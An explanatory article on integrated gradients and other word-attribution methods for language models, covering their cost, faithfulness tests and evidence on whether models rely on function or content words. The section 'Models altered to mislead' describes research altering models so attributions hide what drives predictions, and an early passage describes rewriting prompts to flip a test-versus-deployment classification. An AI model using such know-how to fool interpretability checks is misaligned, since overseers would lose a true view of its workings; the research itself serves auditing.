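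Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts using their lists of high- and low-scoring phrases. This changed the classification to "Deployment" for 59.5% of the prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. The rewriting also replaced artificial names and removed any mention of testing, so it's unclear how much the attributions contributed. Mudrakarta and colleagues' tests with added phrases were more informative about this because they included control phrases made from low-scoring words.

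### Access and cost

Integrated gradients uses gradients with respect to the model's input embeddings, and computing them requires the model's weights. For closed models, such as the versions of GPT and Claude that researchers tested by removing the question, only the companies that own them can run the method. Everyone else has to change the words of the question and compare the answers, or study a model whose weights are public.

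The method can be used on large models. Nguyen and colleagues used GRAINS on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. For the smaller text models, processing 50 TruthfulQA examples took about 96 seconds on one graphics card, including the other calculations that GRAINS requires. However, Nguyen and colleagues used only five steps, and they warn that the amount of computation could still be a problem for very large models.

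The number of gradient computations also depends on how many targets a researcher wants to explain. The log-probability of a whole answer is a single number, so 20 steps require 20 gradient computations, however many tokens the answer contains. Tracing influence through written reasoning requires separate scores for every generated token. With 500 tokens of reasoning and 20 steps for each, one question requires 10,000 gradient computations.

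## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Completeness makes the word scores add up to the change in the answer's probability, but many different sets of scores have the same total. Further tests are needed to find out whether a particular set describes what the model computes.

Scores can look sensible without describing how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose a model answers "12" to the question about Sweden's medals using only the words "how many". Faithful scores would then be high for "how" and "many", even though this looks wrong. If "Sweden" and "medals" scored high instead, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

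Some researchers compare scores with words that people have marked as important. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected texts with such markings, but it points out that agreement with the markings measures only plausibility, not faithfulness, which is how well the scores describe the model. The two can be almost unrelated. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) scored words in three language models using attention and gradients, and the correlation between agreement with people's markings and faithfulness was never larger than 0.04.

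### Deleting the high-scoring words

The most common tests of faithfulness delete words and measure the effect on the answer. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of the model's answer given the full question *x*, and *r* is the set of highest-scoring words, then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

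Suppose the answer "12" has a probability of 0.70 and "many" and "medals" have the highest scores. If the probability is 0.25 without these two words, comprehensiveness is 0.45. If it is 0.60 with only these two words, sufficiency is 0.10. Good scores should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers often average the results for several cut-offs, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Enguehard and others measured comprehensiveness at 20% in the film-review tests they used to compare baselines and paths.

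Comprehensiveness can be low for a word that the model uses if another word provides the same information. For example, suppose the output is 0.1 + 0.8(*h* + *m* − *hm*), so that either "how" or "many" alone raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.4, which seems fair, but deleting only one of them leaves the output at 0.9.

Bastings and Filippova's objection to deletion also applies to both measures, because a question with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. Unusually, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the deletion caused any drop in probability, because nothing else changed. They object that the model never learned how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends partly on the random numbers that training started from.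 People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token gives an input that never appeared in this training, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline has the same problem, because its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the word and that arbitrary output.

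Hase and colleagues address this by also training the model on shortened texts. For every training text, they added a copy with at least half of its words removed at random and kept the original label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Madsen and colleagues similarly train Steerling-8B on masked text. But neither approach helps with a model that is already in use, because retraining it produces a different model.

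Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the best sets of words. Of all the methods they compared, including integrated gradients, only one of their own search methods consistently beat a random search that used the same amount of computation. Random search is hard to beat because it can try many sets and keep the one that does best on the measure. The comparison also shows a weakness of the measures, since a search can find words that pass a deletion test without examining how the model works.

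### Comparing with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.45 is unimpressive if deleting any two words has a similar effect. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the highest-scoring words with random sets of the same size. They keep the top 20% of words and calculate how much of the prediction remains:

retention = (*p*(kept words) − *p*(empty text)) / (*p*(full text) − *p*(empty text)).

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone. The full text therefore raises the probability by 0.28 and the two words alone raise it by 0.22, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If these two words do better than 46 of 50 random sets of words, their win rate is 92%.

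The result depends on how the other words are removed. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the retention in this example fell to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The gap between the two methods was largest for Llama-3.2's attention scores on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate there was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance.

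Across seven language models and four datasets, 18 of the 56 deletion results were worse than chance. Most of these came from gradients, which sometimes gave the highest score to the "a" at the start of a review and ignored words like "gorgeous".

Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on the larger language models because it needed too much memory. They did test it on BERT with five datasets, two of which, BoolQ and MultiRC, consist of questions about passages. It did not beat random words by a statistically significant margin on any example in any of the five datasets, although they describe its results on BERT as strong.

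This result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets per example and corrected for testing about 500 examples at once. With this correction, a method could beat every random set in 49 of 500 examples and still have no significant results. The other three methods they tried also had no significant results on BoolQ and MultiRC. BoolQ's passages average more than 3,500 tokens, and they kept only 512 of those tokens for the test, so the evidence for the answer may often have been missing.

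### Cutting a question down to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the low-scoring words instead. Their method, input reduction, removes the word with the lowest score, computes new scores, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. They scored each word by multiplying its embedding by the gradient, so the results don't directly test integrated gradients.

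One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Reduced questions averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA, where the model had the same design as the one Mudrakarta and colleagues studied. People could no longer answer most of the reduced questions, and their F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7.

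The word "did" does nothing to explain why the model chose this answer, which the passage alone may have made likely. Yet "did" scores very well on the sufficiency measure, where lower is better, with 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13.

The low scores may have been right. "Broncos" had the lowest score in the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" A reader needs this word because the passage says where two teams practiced, but the model gave the same answer without it, with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model rather than the scores, because the model stays confident when the question no longer makes sense.

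A small edit can also change the scores a great deal. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important remaining word to the least important after one other word was removed. These scores came from deleting each word in turn, so the instability isn't specific to gradients. A word's score therefore applies only to the exact question it was computed for.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about reduced questions. The average reduced length on SQuAD rose to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" Hase and colleagues instead keep the original label, which teaches the model how likely each answer is given the remaining words. The two kinds of training could give different sufficiency scores for the same words, so the measure partly reflects how the model learned to handle incomplete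 text.

A result from Feng and colleagues also suggests that responses to incomplete text are not purely arbitrary. They took 150 reduced examples from a model that compares sentences and gave them to a model with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Both models had probably learned the same shortcuts from the data.

### Planting words that decide the answer

Different methods can give very different scores for the same model and text. In one film review, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* reports that the word "eastwood" had the highest score by one method, the lowest by two others, and a middling score by integrated gradients. To find out which methods to trust, the researchers trained models in which they knew the decisive words:

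1. Invent tokens that don't appear in the original data.
2. Insert them into copies of some training texts, and let the tokens determine the label. The label might depend on a single token, on a token that counts only when another is present, or on the order of two tokens.
3. Train a model on the original texts and these copies together.
4. Check that it gets nearly every altered test text right, while a model trained only on the original texts does no better than chance.
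5. Compute word scores for the altered texts, and check whether the planted tokens come top.

The researchers used two collections of film reviews and one of online comments, which gave nine combinations of data and shortcut. They tried integrated gradients in eight configurations, with the logit or the probability as the target, a zero or mask baseline, and 100 or 1,000 steps. They also tried a padding baseline. In the results for BERT below, precision is the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking, averaged over the nine combinations.

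| Method | Target | Baseline | Average precision | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | logit | mask | 0.65 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | logit | zero | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | logit | padding | 0.36 | 0.14–0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | probability | mask | 0.46 | 0.28–0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | probability | zero | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | probability | padding | 0.27 | 0.10–0.81 |
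| Length of the gradient | either | none | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 |

These figures are for 1,000 steps, but using 100 made little difference. The choice of baseline and target mattered much more. Even the best configuration of integrated gradients did far worse than the length of the plain gradient.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as multiplying the input by the gradient, for every target tested. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector before its first layer. If the path shrinks the whole vector towards zero, the rescaling undoes the shrinking, and the output barely changes until the path reaches zero. The gradients along the path then contain almost no information about the change in output that the scores are supposed to divide among the tokens.

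The results were very different for LSTMs, an older type of network that processes words in order. With a zero baseline and the logit as the target, integrated gradients had an average precision of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the length of the gradient. This is encouraging for Mudrakarta and colleagues' work on questions about images, because the model they studied, by Kazemi and Elqursh, processes the question with an LSTM. They used a padding baseline with the probability as the target, and this combination had a precision between 0.67 and 0.95 for LSTMs on the film reviews.

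A planted token is an unusually easy target because it determines the label almost regardless of the rest of the text, so a method that fails to find it is suspect. A method that finds planted tokens may still fail on real questions, where a word's effect usually depends on the context.

### Predicting the effect of realistic edits

Ye and colleagues tested whether scores for a question and its passage could predict what a model would do when the text changed. They avoided unnatural inputs by replacing facts or adding sentences instead of deleting words.

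The model correctly answered "yes" to a question about whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the description of each film, which suggests that the model had compared them. Ye and colleagues then changed one or both of these words to "romance". The model still answered "yes" every time, so it apparently had not compared them. Their pairwise method, which scores links between words, had given little weight to links involving "documentary". Those scores looked less sensible, but they better predicted how the model would respond to the changes.

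They repeated this test with 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. For each question, they added up the scores of the words the model should have compared. If the total was above a threshold, they predicted the model would change its answer in at least one edited version.

Ye and colleagues also tested 50 "bridge" questions, which require finding one fact in order to look up another. One example asks what title the IFFHS, a football organization, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in a 1992 vote. Answering it requires identifying the father, but a model might take a shortcut and look for anyone who was voted something in 1992. They added sentences such as "Robert Lewandowski was voted to be the World's Best Striker in 1992." They predicted that these sentences would fool the model if most of the question's attribution went to its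 main part and little to the words identifying the person.

The last test used misleading ADDSENT sentences. The table shows how often each method's prediction was correct. LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple linear model to the results.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
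| Model's confidence | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Layer-wise pairwise scores | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

Integrated gradients did better than the model's confidence in all three tests, so its scores contained some information about the model's behavior. However, it never did better than LIME or SHAP. The pairwise method did best, probably because these tasks depend on matching words in different parts of the text.

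The samples were small. With 50 questions, 72% means 36 correct predictions, and the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. On bridge questions, the pairwise method's lead over integrated gradients was three questions, which was not statistically significant. Ye and colleagues also chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the questions they were testing, so all the scoring methods would probably do worse on new ones.

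A wrong prediction may also come from the rule that turned the scores into a prediction. That rule just added up the scores of a few words, and a different rule might predict better from the same scores. But none of the methods could account for the effect of paragraph order. Changing the order often changed the answer, and scores for words can't show that a model tends to choose answers from the first paragraph.

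### What the scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their main theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

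An input's attribution does not determine how the output would respond to a small change in that input. Suppose a model has a single input, and its output goes from 0 to 0.8 as the input goes from 0 at the baseline to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 whether the output is still rising when the input reaches 1, has already leveled off at 0.8, or has peaked at 1.0 and is falling. Increasing the input slightly would raise the output in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third. Linearity extends this to models that add up a separate function of each input, because each function can have any of these shapes.

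The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the inputs vary continuously and the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the second assumption.

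Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide which of two behaviors a model has near the input, such as rising or falling. Let *a* be the probability of a correct decision in the worst case among models with one behavior, and *b* the same for models with the other. The theorem states that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives *a* = *b* = 0.5, so no rule that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to do better. A positive score does not guarantee that increasing an input raises the output, nor does a score of zero guarantee that the input has no effect.

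For questions, the theorem applies most naturally to replacing one word with another, such as "after" with "before". Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of inputs, and the entries of a word's embedding could form one such group. The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word, because deletion moves the word all the way to the baseline. But the "how many" example showed that integrated gradients doesn't predict the effect of deletion either.

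A worst-case result doesn't show how often the method fails on models that people actually train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of curves, *f*(*x*) = *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a randomly chosen *a*, and proved that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five datasets of numerical records and three of images. In almost all of the tests, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether small changes to an input would affect the output and in which direction. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test on text, where Ye and colleagues found that integrated gradients did better than guessing.

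The theorem also leaves several ways to get reliable answers. Attributions correctly describe a linear model, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If an input can change by up to δ, the output changes by at most *L* times as much as the input, and the smallest effect of interest is ε, then *n* random changes detect a real effect with a probability of at least

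1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs in one example. But one extra run is enough to test whether a specific edit to the question, such as replacing "after" with "before", changes the answer.

### Models altered to mislead

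A model's developer may also want to hide how it works. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that a developer can alter a model so that its gradients point to irrelevant words while its predictions stay almost the same. On film reviews, the altered model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. On SQuAD, its F1 score was 83.3, compared with 85.2 for the original.

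The researchers altered one SQuAD model so that its gradients would favor stop words. The table shows how often the highest-scoring token in the question and passage was a stop word.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 40.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.9% | 13.6% |

Integrated gradients was the method least affected by the alteration in nearly all of the tests. In one test, the model classified biographies as those of surgeons or physicians and relied heavily on gender. After the alteration, integrated gradients still showed that words like "he" and "her" were important, but the other two methods did not.

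Wang and colleagues credit the axiom of implementation invariance with protecting integrated gradients from manipulation, since the original and altered models gave nearly the same outputs and therefore received similar attributions. This protection is incomplete because two models can agree on real text but differ on the blended inputs along the path. Under a stronger manipulation, integrated gradients gave a stop word the highest score in 46.7% of film reviews, up from 10.0%. Wang and colleagues recommend using several very different methods, including some that don't use gradients.

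### Using scores to decide what to test

Many of these objections apply to someone who looks at the scores and stops there. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to form hypotheses, then tested them by editing the questions. Ye and colleagues also start with a hypothesis about the model and check it with edited text. If an edit changes the answer, the model's behavior is the evidence, whether or not the score that suggested the edit was faithful.

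In the documentary example, three edited versions were enough to refute what the scores suggested. The impossibility theorem limits only what people can conclude from attributions alone, so it doesn't rule out testing with edits.

Scores can also reduce the number of edits that need testing. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a ten-word question has about 300,000 possible one-word substitutions, so researchers need a way to narrow the choice. But integrated gradients should then be compared with methods of finding promising edits that need less computation, such as deleting each word in turn.

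Testing hypotheses by editing only high-scoring words also fails to detect words that wrongly receive low scores. In the min(*x*₁, *x*₂) example, integrated gradients gave zero to an input that the output depended on. Editing a random sample of low-scoring words as well would show how often this happens, and each edit would take one run.

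## Do models rely on content words or function words?

Besides using attributions to choose which questions to edit, Mudrakarta and colleagues concluded that their image model "relies largely on generic words" and that nouns and other informative words often get very low scores. For questions about tables, they concluded that words like "in", "at" and "the" influenced Neural Programmer's choice of operations more than nouns and adjectives did.

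Using function words, ignoring content words, and being misled by function words are three different findings, and none implies the others. A model uses function words if removing or replacing them changes its output. It ignores a content word if changing that word should change the answer but doesn't. It is misled by function words if adding a phrase that preserves the question's meaning changes its answer. For example, a model could use "how many" to choose a numerical answer and "Sweden" to find the right row of the table. It would then be using function words without ignoring content words.

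### Where to draw the line

Linguists do not agree on a sharp boundary between content words and function words. Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022), in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, describe a continuum on which prepositions are more functional than nouns but less functional than articles, because many prepositions express a place or direction. The preposition "after", for example, can decide the answer to a question.

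Researchers therefore separate content words from function words in different ways. Mudrakarta and colleagues picked 56 stop words by hand. Halbe defines "content-free" words as those that don't depend on the context, such as prepositions, determiners and qualifiers like "many". *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) uses the stop-word list from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) lists 116 determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, leaving out pronouns, numerals and quantifiers such as "many". The table shows how these definitions classify four words.

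| Definition | "the" | "after" | "many" | "draw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudrakarta and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| Halbe | yes | yes | yes | no |
| NLTK | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |

The 2018 conclusion depends heavily on how content-free words are defined. Nearly all of the image model's six top-scoring words are content-free by Halbe's definition, but only "is" and "there" are on Mudrakarta and colleagues' list of stop words. None of the top five items for tables is on that list.

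The words that triggered Neural Programmer's operations don't support the claim that "in", "at" and "the" matter more than nouns. Mudrakarta and colleagues list the main triggers for each of 12 operations. Excluding the special matching tokens, the lists have 70 entries, only eight of which are on their stop-word list. "The" appears for three operations, "at" for two and "in" for none, while the noun "number" appears for four.

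Many of the other triggers are grammatically function words, but they often have an obvious connection with the operation. For example, "more" and "than" trigger the operation that selects values above a threshold. It would be strange if nouns like "Sweden" dominated these lists, because an operation like "count" applies equally to medals, floors and films, so its triggers have to be words that occur in questions about all of them. Nouns should matter more for choosing a column, but the researchers don't list the question words that trigger each column.

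### Counting top scores favors common words

Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by the number of questions in which each scored highest. Suppose that "what" scores highest in 100 of the 400 questions that contain it, and "umbrella" in 8 of 10. "What" would rank far above "umbrella" by this count, even though it scores highest in only 25% of its questions, compared with 80% for "umbrella".

Counting how often each word scores highest makes sense for the overstability test, which measures how few words a model needs across a whole set of questions. Keeping "what" helps with more questions than keeping "umbrella". But these counts can't show that a model relies little on nouns, because most nouns are rare. Suppose "what" scored highest in 100 questions and 50 nouns like "umbrella" scored highest in 8 each. Together the nouns would score highest in 400 questions, but each would still rank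 below "what".

Adding up the scores causes a similar problem. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that scores for single texts are noisy, so a word like "the" can accumulate a high total even if it is irrelevant to the model. This is especially likely if researchers add up absolute values, because the errors can't cancel. If the score of "the" is off by 0.01 on average and the word occurs 1,000 times, its total is 10, twice that of a noun that scores 0.5 in each of 10 questions.

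Dividing by the number of occurrences solves this problem, but then a word that occurs once and happens to score highly goes to the top of the list. *TopEx* (2023), which combines Shapley values from many texts, lets the user adjust a weight that can remove the effect of frequency.

Halbe calculated both the total and the average score of each word. Words such as "what" and "many" consistently scored high, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain their scores. But Halbe considered only content-free words, in order to build phrases that wouldn't change a question's meaning, so the result compares function words only with each other, not with nouns.

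To show that a model neglects nouns, one could compare their share of the top scores with their share of the question words. If nouns made up 30% of the words but received only 15% of the top scores, that would be evidence of neglect. Mudrakarta and colleagues give no such figures.

### Distance from the baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance between the baseline and the word's embedding. A class of words that lies farther from the baseline can therefore get larger scores even if its gradients are no larger.

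With a zero baseline, a word's distance from the baseline is the length of its embedding. BERT's embeddings have an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most common words and 1.45 for the rarest group. If the gradients were equally large and equally well aligned with the embeddings, the rare words would score about 1.5 times as high. Function words are common, so this would lower their scores relative to most nouns' and make a high score for "the" more impressive. But Mudrakarta and colleagues used a padding baseline, and they don't report how far each class of words was from it.

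The direction of the effect also varies between models. According to *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, English BERT's contextual vectors for rare words are far from zero, but in multilingual BERT the vectors for frequent words are. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites an earlier finding that matches the English BERT pattern. These vectors matter when researchers apply integrated gradients to a model's inner layers.

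Even a clear difference in length would be hard to interpret. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that its analysis cannot separate the effects of being frequent from those of being a function word, because the two are too closely correlated. It also finds that only the 100 most common words end up with embeddings unrelated to their random starting values. For rarer words, which are mostly content words, part of the embedding's distance from the baseline may therefore be left over from those starting values.

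A larger score for a word farther from the baseline isn't necessarily an error. In a linear model, a large input contributes more than a small one with the same coefficient. It becomes a problem when someone attributes the whole difference between word classes to what the words mean. Reporting each class's average distance from the baseline alongside its average score would show how much of the difference could come from distance.

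Some words can also score higher than others for reasons unrelated to the text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that integrated gradients tended to score full stops above commas, and argues that such differences can come from the attribution method, the type of model or the random numbers used in training. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "and" often had the largest gradients partway along the path, which may be another example. Mudrakarta and colleagues analyzed one trained network for each task, so they couldn't check whether the same words would score highly in a network trained with different random numbers.

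### Which classes score highest

Ramnath and colleagues give figures by word class for the five highest-scoring passage words at each layer of BERT. They were surprised that stop words and punctuation each made up roughly 10% of these words, about the same share as verbs or adjectives. To judge whether 10% is a lot, we need to know how common stop words and punctuation are in the passages.

Sugawara and colleagues' counts give an estimate of each word type's share of a SQuAD passage. The average passage has 147.6 tokens, of which 50.8 are stop words and 76.6 are content words. The remaining 20 or so are punctuation. The table compares these shares with the range Ramnath and colleagues found across BERT's 12 layers. For content words, it adds up their figures for nouns, numbers, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

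| Class | SQuAD: share of passage | SQuAD: share of top five | DuoRC: share of passage | DuoRC: share of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 52% | 72–82% | 52% | 75–86% |
| Stop words | 34% | 11–20% | 44% | 8–13% |
| Punctuation | 14% | 5–12% | 4% | 6–13% |

On both collections, stop words were much rarer among the top-scoring words than in the passages. On SQuAD, nouns and numbers alone made up 47% to 58% of the five top-scoring words. The comparison is approximate because Ramnath and colleagues don't say which stop-word list they used, and the two studies used different versions of DuoRC. But the gap is too large to be explained by a slightly different stop-word list.

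Answer words could partly explain why stop words are underrepresented among the top-scoring words. BERT has to pick out the answer, which usually consists of nouns or numbers, and answer words made up 26% to 35% of the five top-scoring words on SQuAD. But even if none of those answer words were stop words, stop words would make up at most 29% of the other top-scoring words, which is still below their 34% share of the passage.

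These figures suggest that BERT relied more on the passage's content words than on its function words, subject to the caveats about distance. They are consistent with the 2018 conclusion, which was about the words of the question. We might well expect function words to score higher in the question, which contains the cues to the type of answer, than in the passage, which contains the answer and many wrong candidates.

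*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) compares word classes in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. The researchers gave the models ten words of a story at a time and scored how much each word influenced the prediction of the next one. In all three models, content words had a higher median score than function words, and prepositions scored lowest. Interjections, which the researchers counted as content words, scored highest, while adverbs and numerals scored about as low as function words.

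The scores for this comparison apparently didn't come from integrated gradients. Rahimi and colleagues tried integrated gradients and three other attribution methods, but continued with two simpler ones, the size of the gradient and the gradient times the input.

Rahimi and colleagues also used conductance, an extension of integrated gradients that measures how much of the attribution passes through each layer. In the early layers, conductance was higher for content words. In the last layer, it was the same for every word class, because nearly all of it went to the most recent word, regardless of its class. They note that this may simply reflect the design of these models, which predict the next word from the vector at the last position. So the difference between word classes can depend on the layer examined. Predicting the next word of a story is also a different task from answering a question,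 which limits what these results can show about questions.

### Removing a whole class of words from the passage

Without using attributions, Sugawara and colleagues tested how much a model relies on content words and stop words. They trained a large version of BERT on ten collections of questions, then replaced either the content words or the stop words of each passage with a token for unknown words. They also shortened the question to its question word, such as "what" or "how", or removed the whole question. The table gives F1 scores for three of the collections.

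| Input | SQuAD | DuoRC | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question and passage | 91.5 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Passage without stop words | 80.7 | 47.9 | 56.2 |
| The same, with a model trained on such passages | 85.4 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Passage without content words | 17.4 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Question word only | 15.2 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| No question | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Removing the stop words lowered BERT's score on SQuAD by 10.8 points, so the model did use them. Some of this drop occurred because the altered passages were unfamiliar to the model. A model trained on passages without stop words or punctuation scored only 6.1 points below the original.

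Removing the content words lowered the score by 74.1 points, far more than removing the stop words did. Sugawara and colleagues removed more content words than stop words, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the loss was about one point for each content word in the average passage and about 0.2 points for each stop word. A better explanation is that removing the content words usually hides the answer. The test therefore shows that a model needs the passage's content words, but not that it uses them well.

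BERT scored above 40% on some multiple-choice tests when the passage was reduced to its function words, where guessing would give 25%. Sugawara and colleagues find this remarkable, but their results with empty passages suggest that the function words contributed little to these scores.

| Test | Function words only | Empty passage |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 44.0% | 40.3% |
| MCTest | 32.2% | 32.5% |
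| MultiRC | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| SWAG | 68.9% | 71.7% |

In three of the four tests, the function words added almost nothing or made the result worse. The model must have got most of its correct answers from the question and the options.

Function words such as "not", "every", "more" and "if" can completely change the meaning of a sentence, but removing them lowered BERT's score on SQuAD by only 0.5 points. The average passage contained just two such words, and few questions are likely to depend on them. An average score can therefore hide a serious failure on the questions where "not" decides the answer.

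Sugawara and colleagues also looked at 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly. When the stop words were removed from the passage, people could still answer all of them, while BERT scored 86.7%. The researchers suggest that BERT may rely on content words more than people do, but its lower score without function words seems to be evidence for the opposite. However, the difference was not significant with only 20 questions, and the unusual input could also explain it.

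### Shortening the question

The last two rows of the F1 table are more relevant to the 2018 claim because they concern the question. On SQuAD, BERT scored only 3.2 points higher with the question word alone than with no question. The image model, by contrast, kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left.

Knowing the type of answer probably narrows the choice much less in a passage than in an image. An image model asked for a color can often answer with the most prominent one in the photograph. A passage about a war may contain a dozen names and as many dates, so "who" or "when" alone isn't enough to identify the answer.

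Feng and colleagues found that a model could often give the same answer after they cut the question to two or three words. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the SQuAD result, because the two studies used different methods and models. Feng and colleagues searched for a suitable set of words separately for each question and required only that the answer stay the same, while Sugawara and colleagues applied one rule to every question.

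Sugawara and colleagues' test shows that BERT needed more than the question word, but not which other words it needed, because shortening a question to "how" removes "many" and "after" as well as the nouns. A more direct test would compare the effect of removing only the nouns with the effect of removing only an equal number of other words.

### Removing stop words from language-model prompts

Newer language models also do worse without function words. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed different kinds of tokens from two tests, MMLU and BABILong. BABILong hides the facts needed for an answer in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. In one condition, they asked GPT-4o to delete only the stop words and punctuation that it could remove without changing the meaning. The averages for the four models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, are as follows:

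| Removed | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stop words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Deleting every stop word lowered accuracy on MMLU by 5.2 points, about a third of the models' advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that loss is justified, because these deletions can change what a question means. GPT-4o's deletions are a better test of whether models use words that a reader could do without, and they still lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on MMLU and 4.5 on BABILong.

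On BABILong, GPT-4o's selective deletions surprisingly reduced the performance of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B more than deleting all the stop words did. GPT-4o may have removed too much from such long texts, or the differences may be partly due to chance.

Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models store information about earlier words at function words and punctuation. They trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token, and it did best with determiners and punctuation and worst with nouns. If a model stores information about several earlier words at "the", deleting "the" could harm the model's answer for reasons that have little to do with the word's meaning.

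In integrated gradients, a padding baseline blanks a word but keeps its position, whereas deletion removes the position too. A word can therefore have a low attribution and still be harmful to delete. Razzhigaev and colleagues didn't delete equal numbers of content words, so their results show that the models used function words, but not that they relied on them more than on content words.

### Function words as cues to grammar

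Yang and colleagues give a reason why a good model should use function words. They trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text, either unchanged or with altered function words, and then tested them on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model that guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7% |
| Function words in the right places but chosen at random | 67.0% |
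| No function words | 60.7% |

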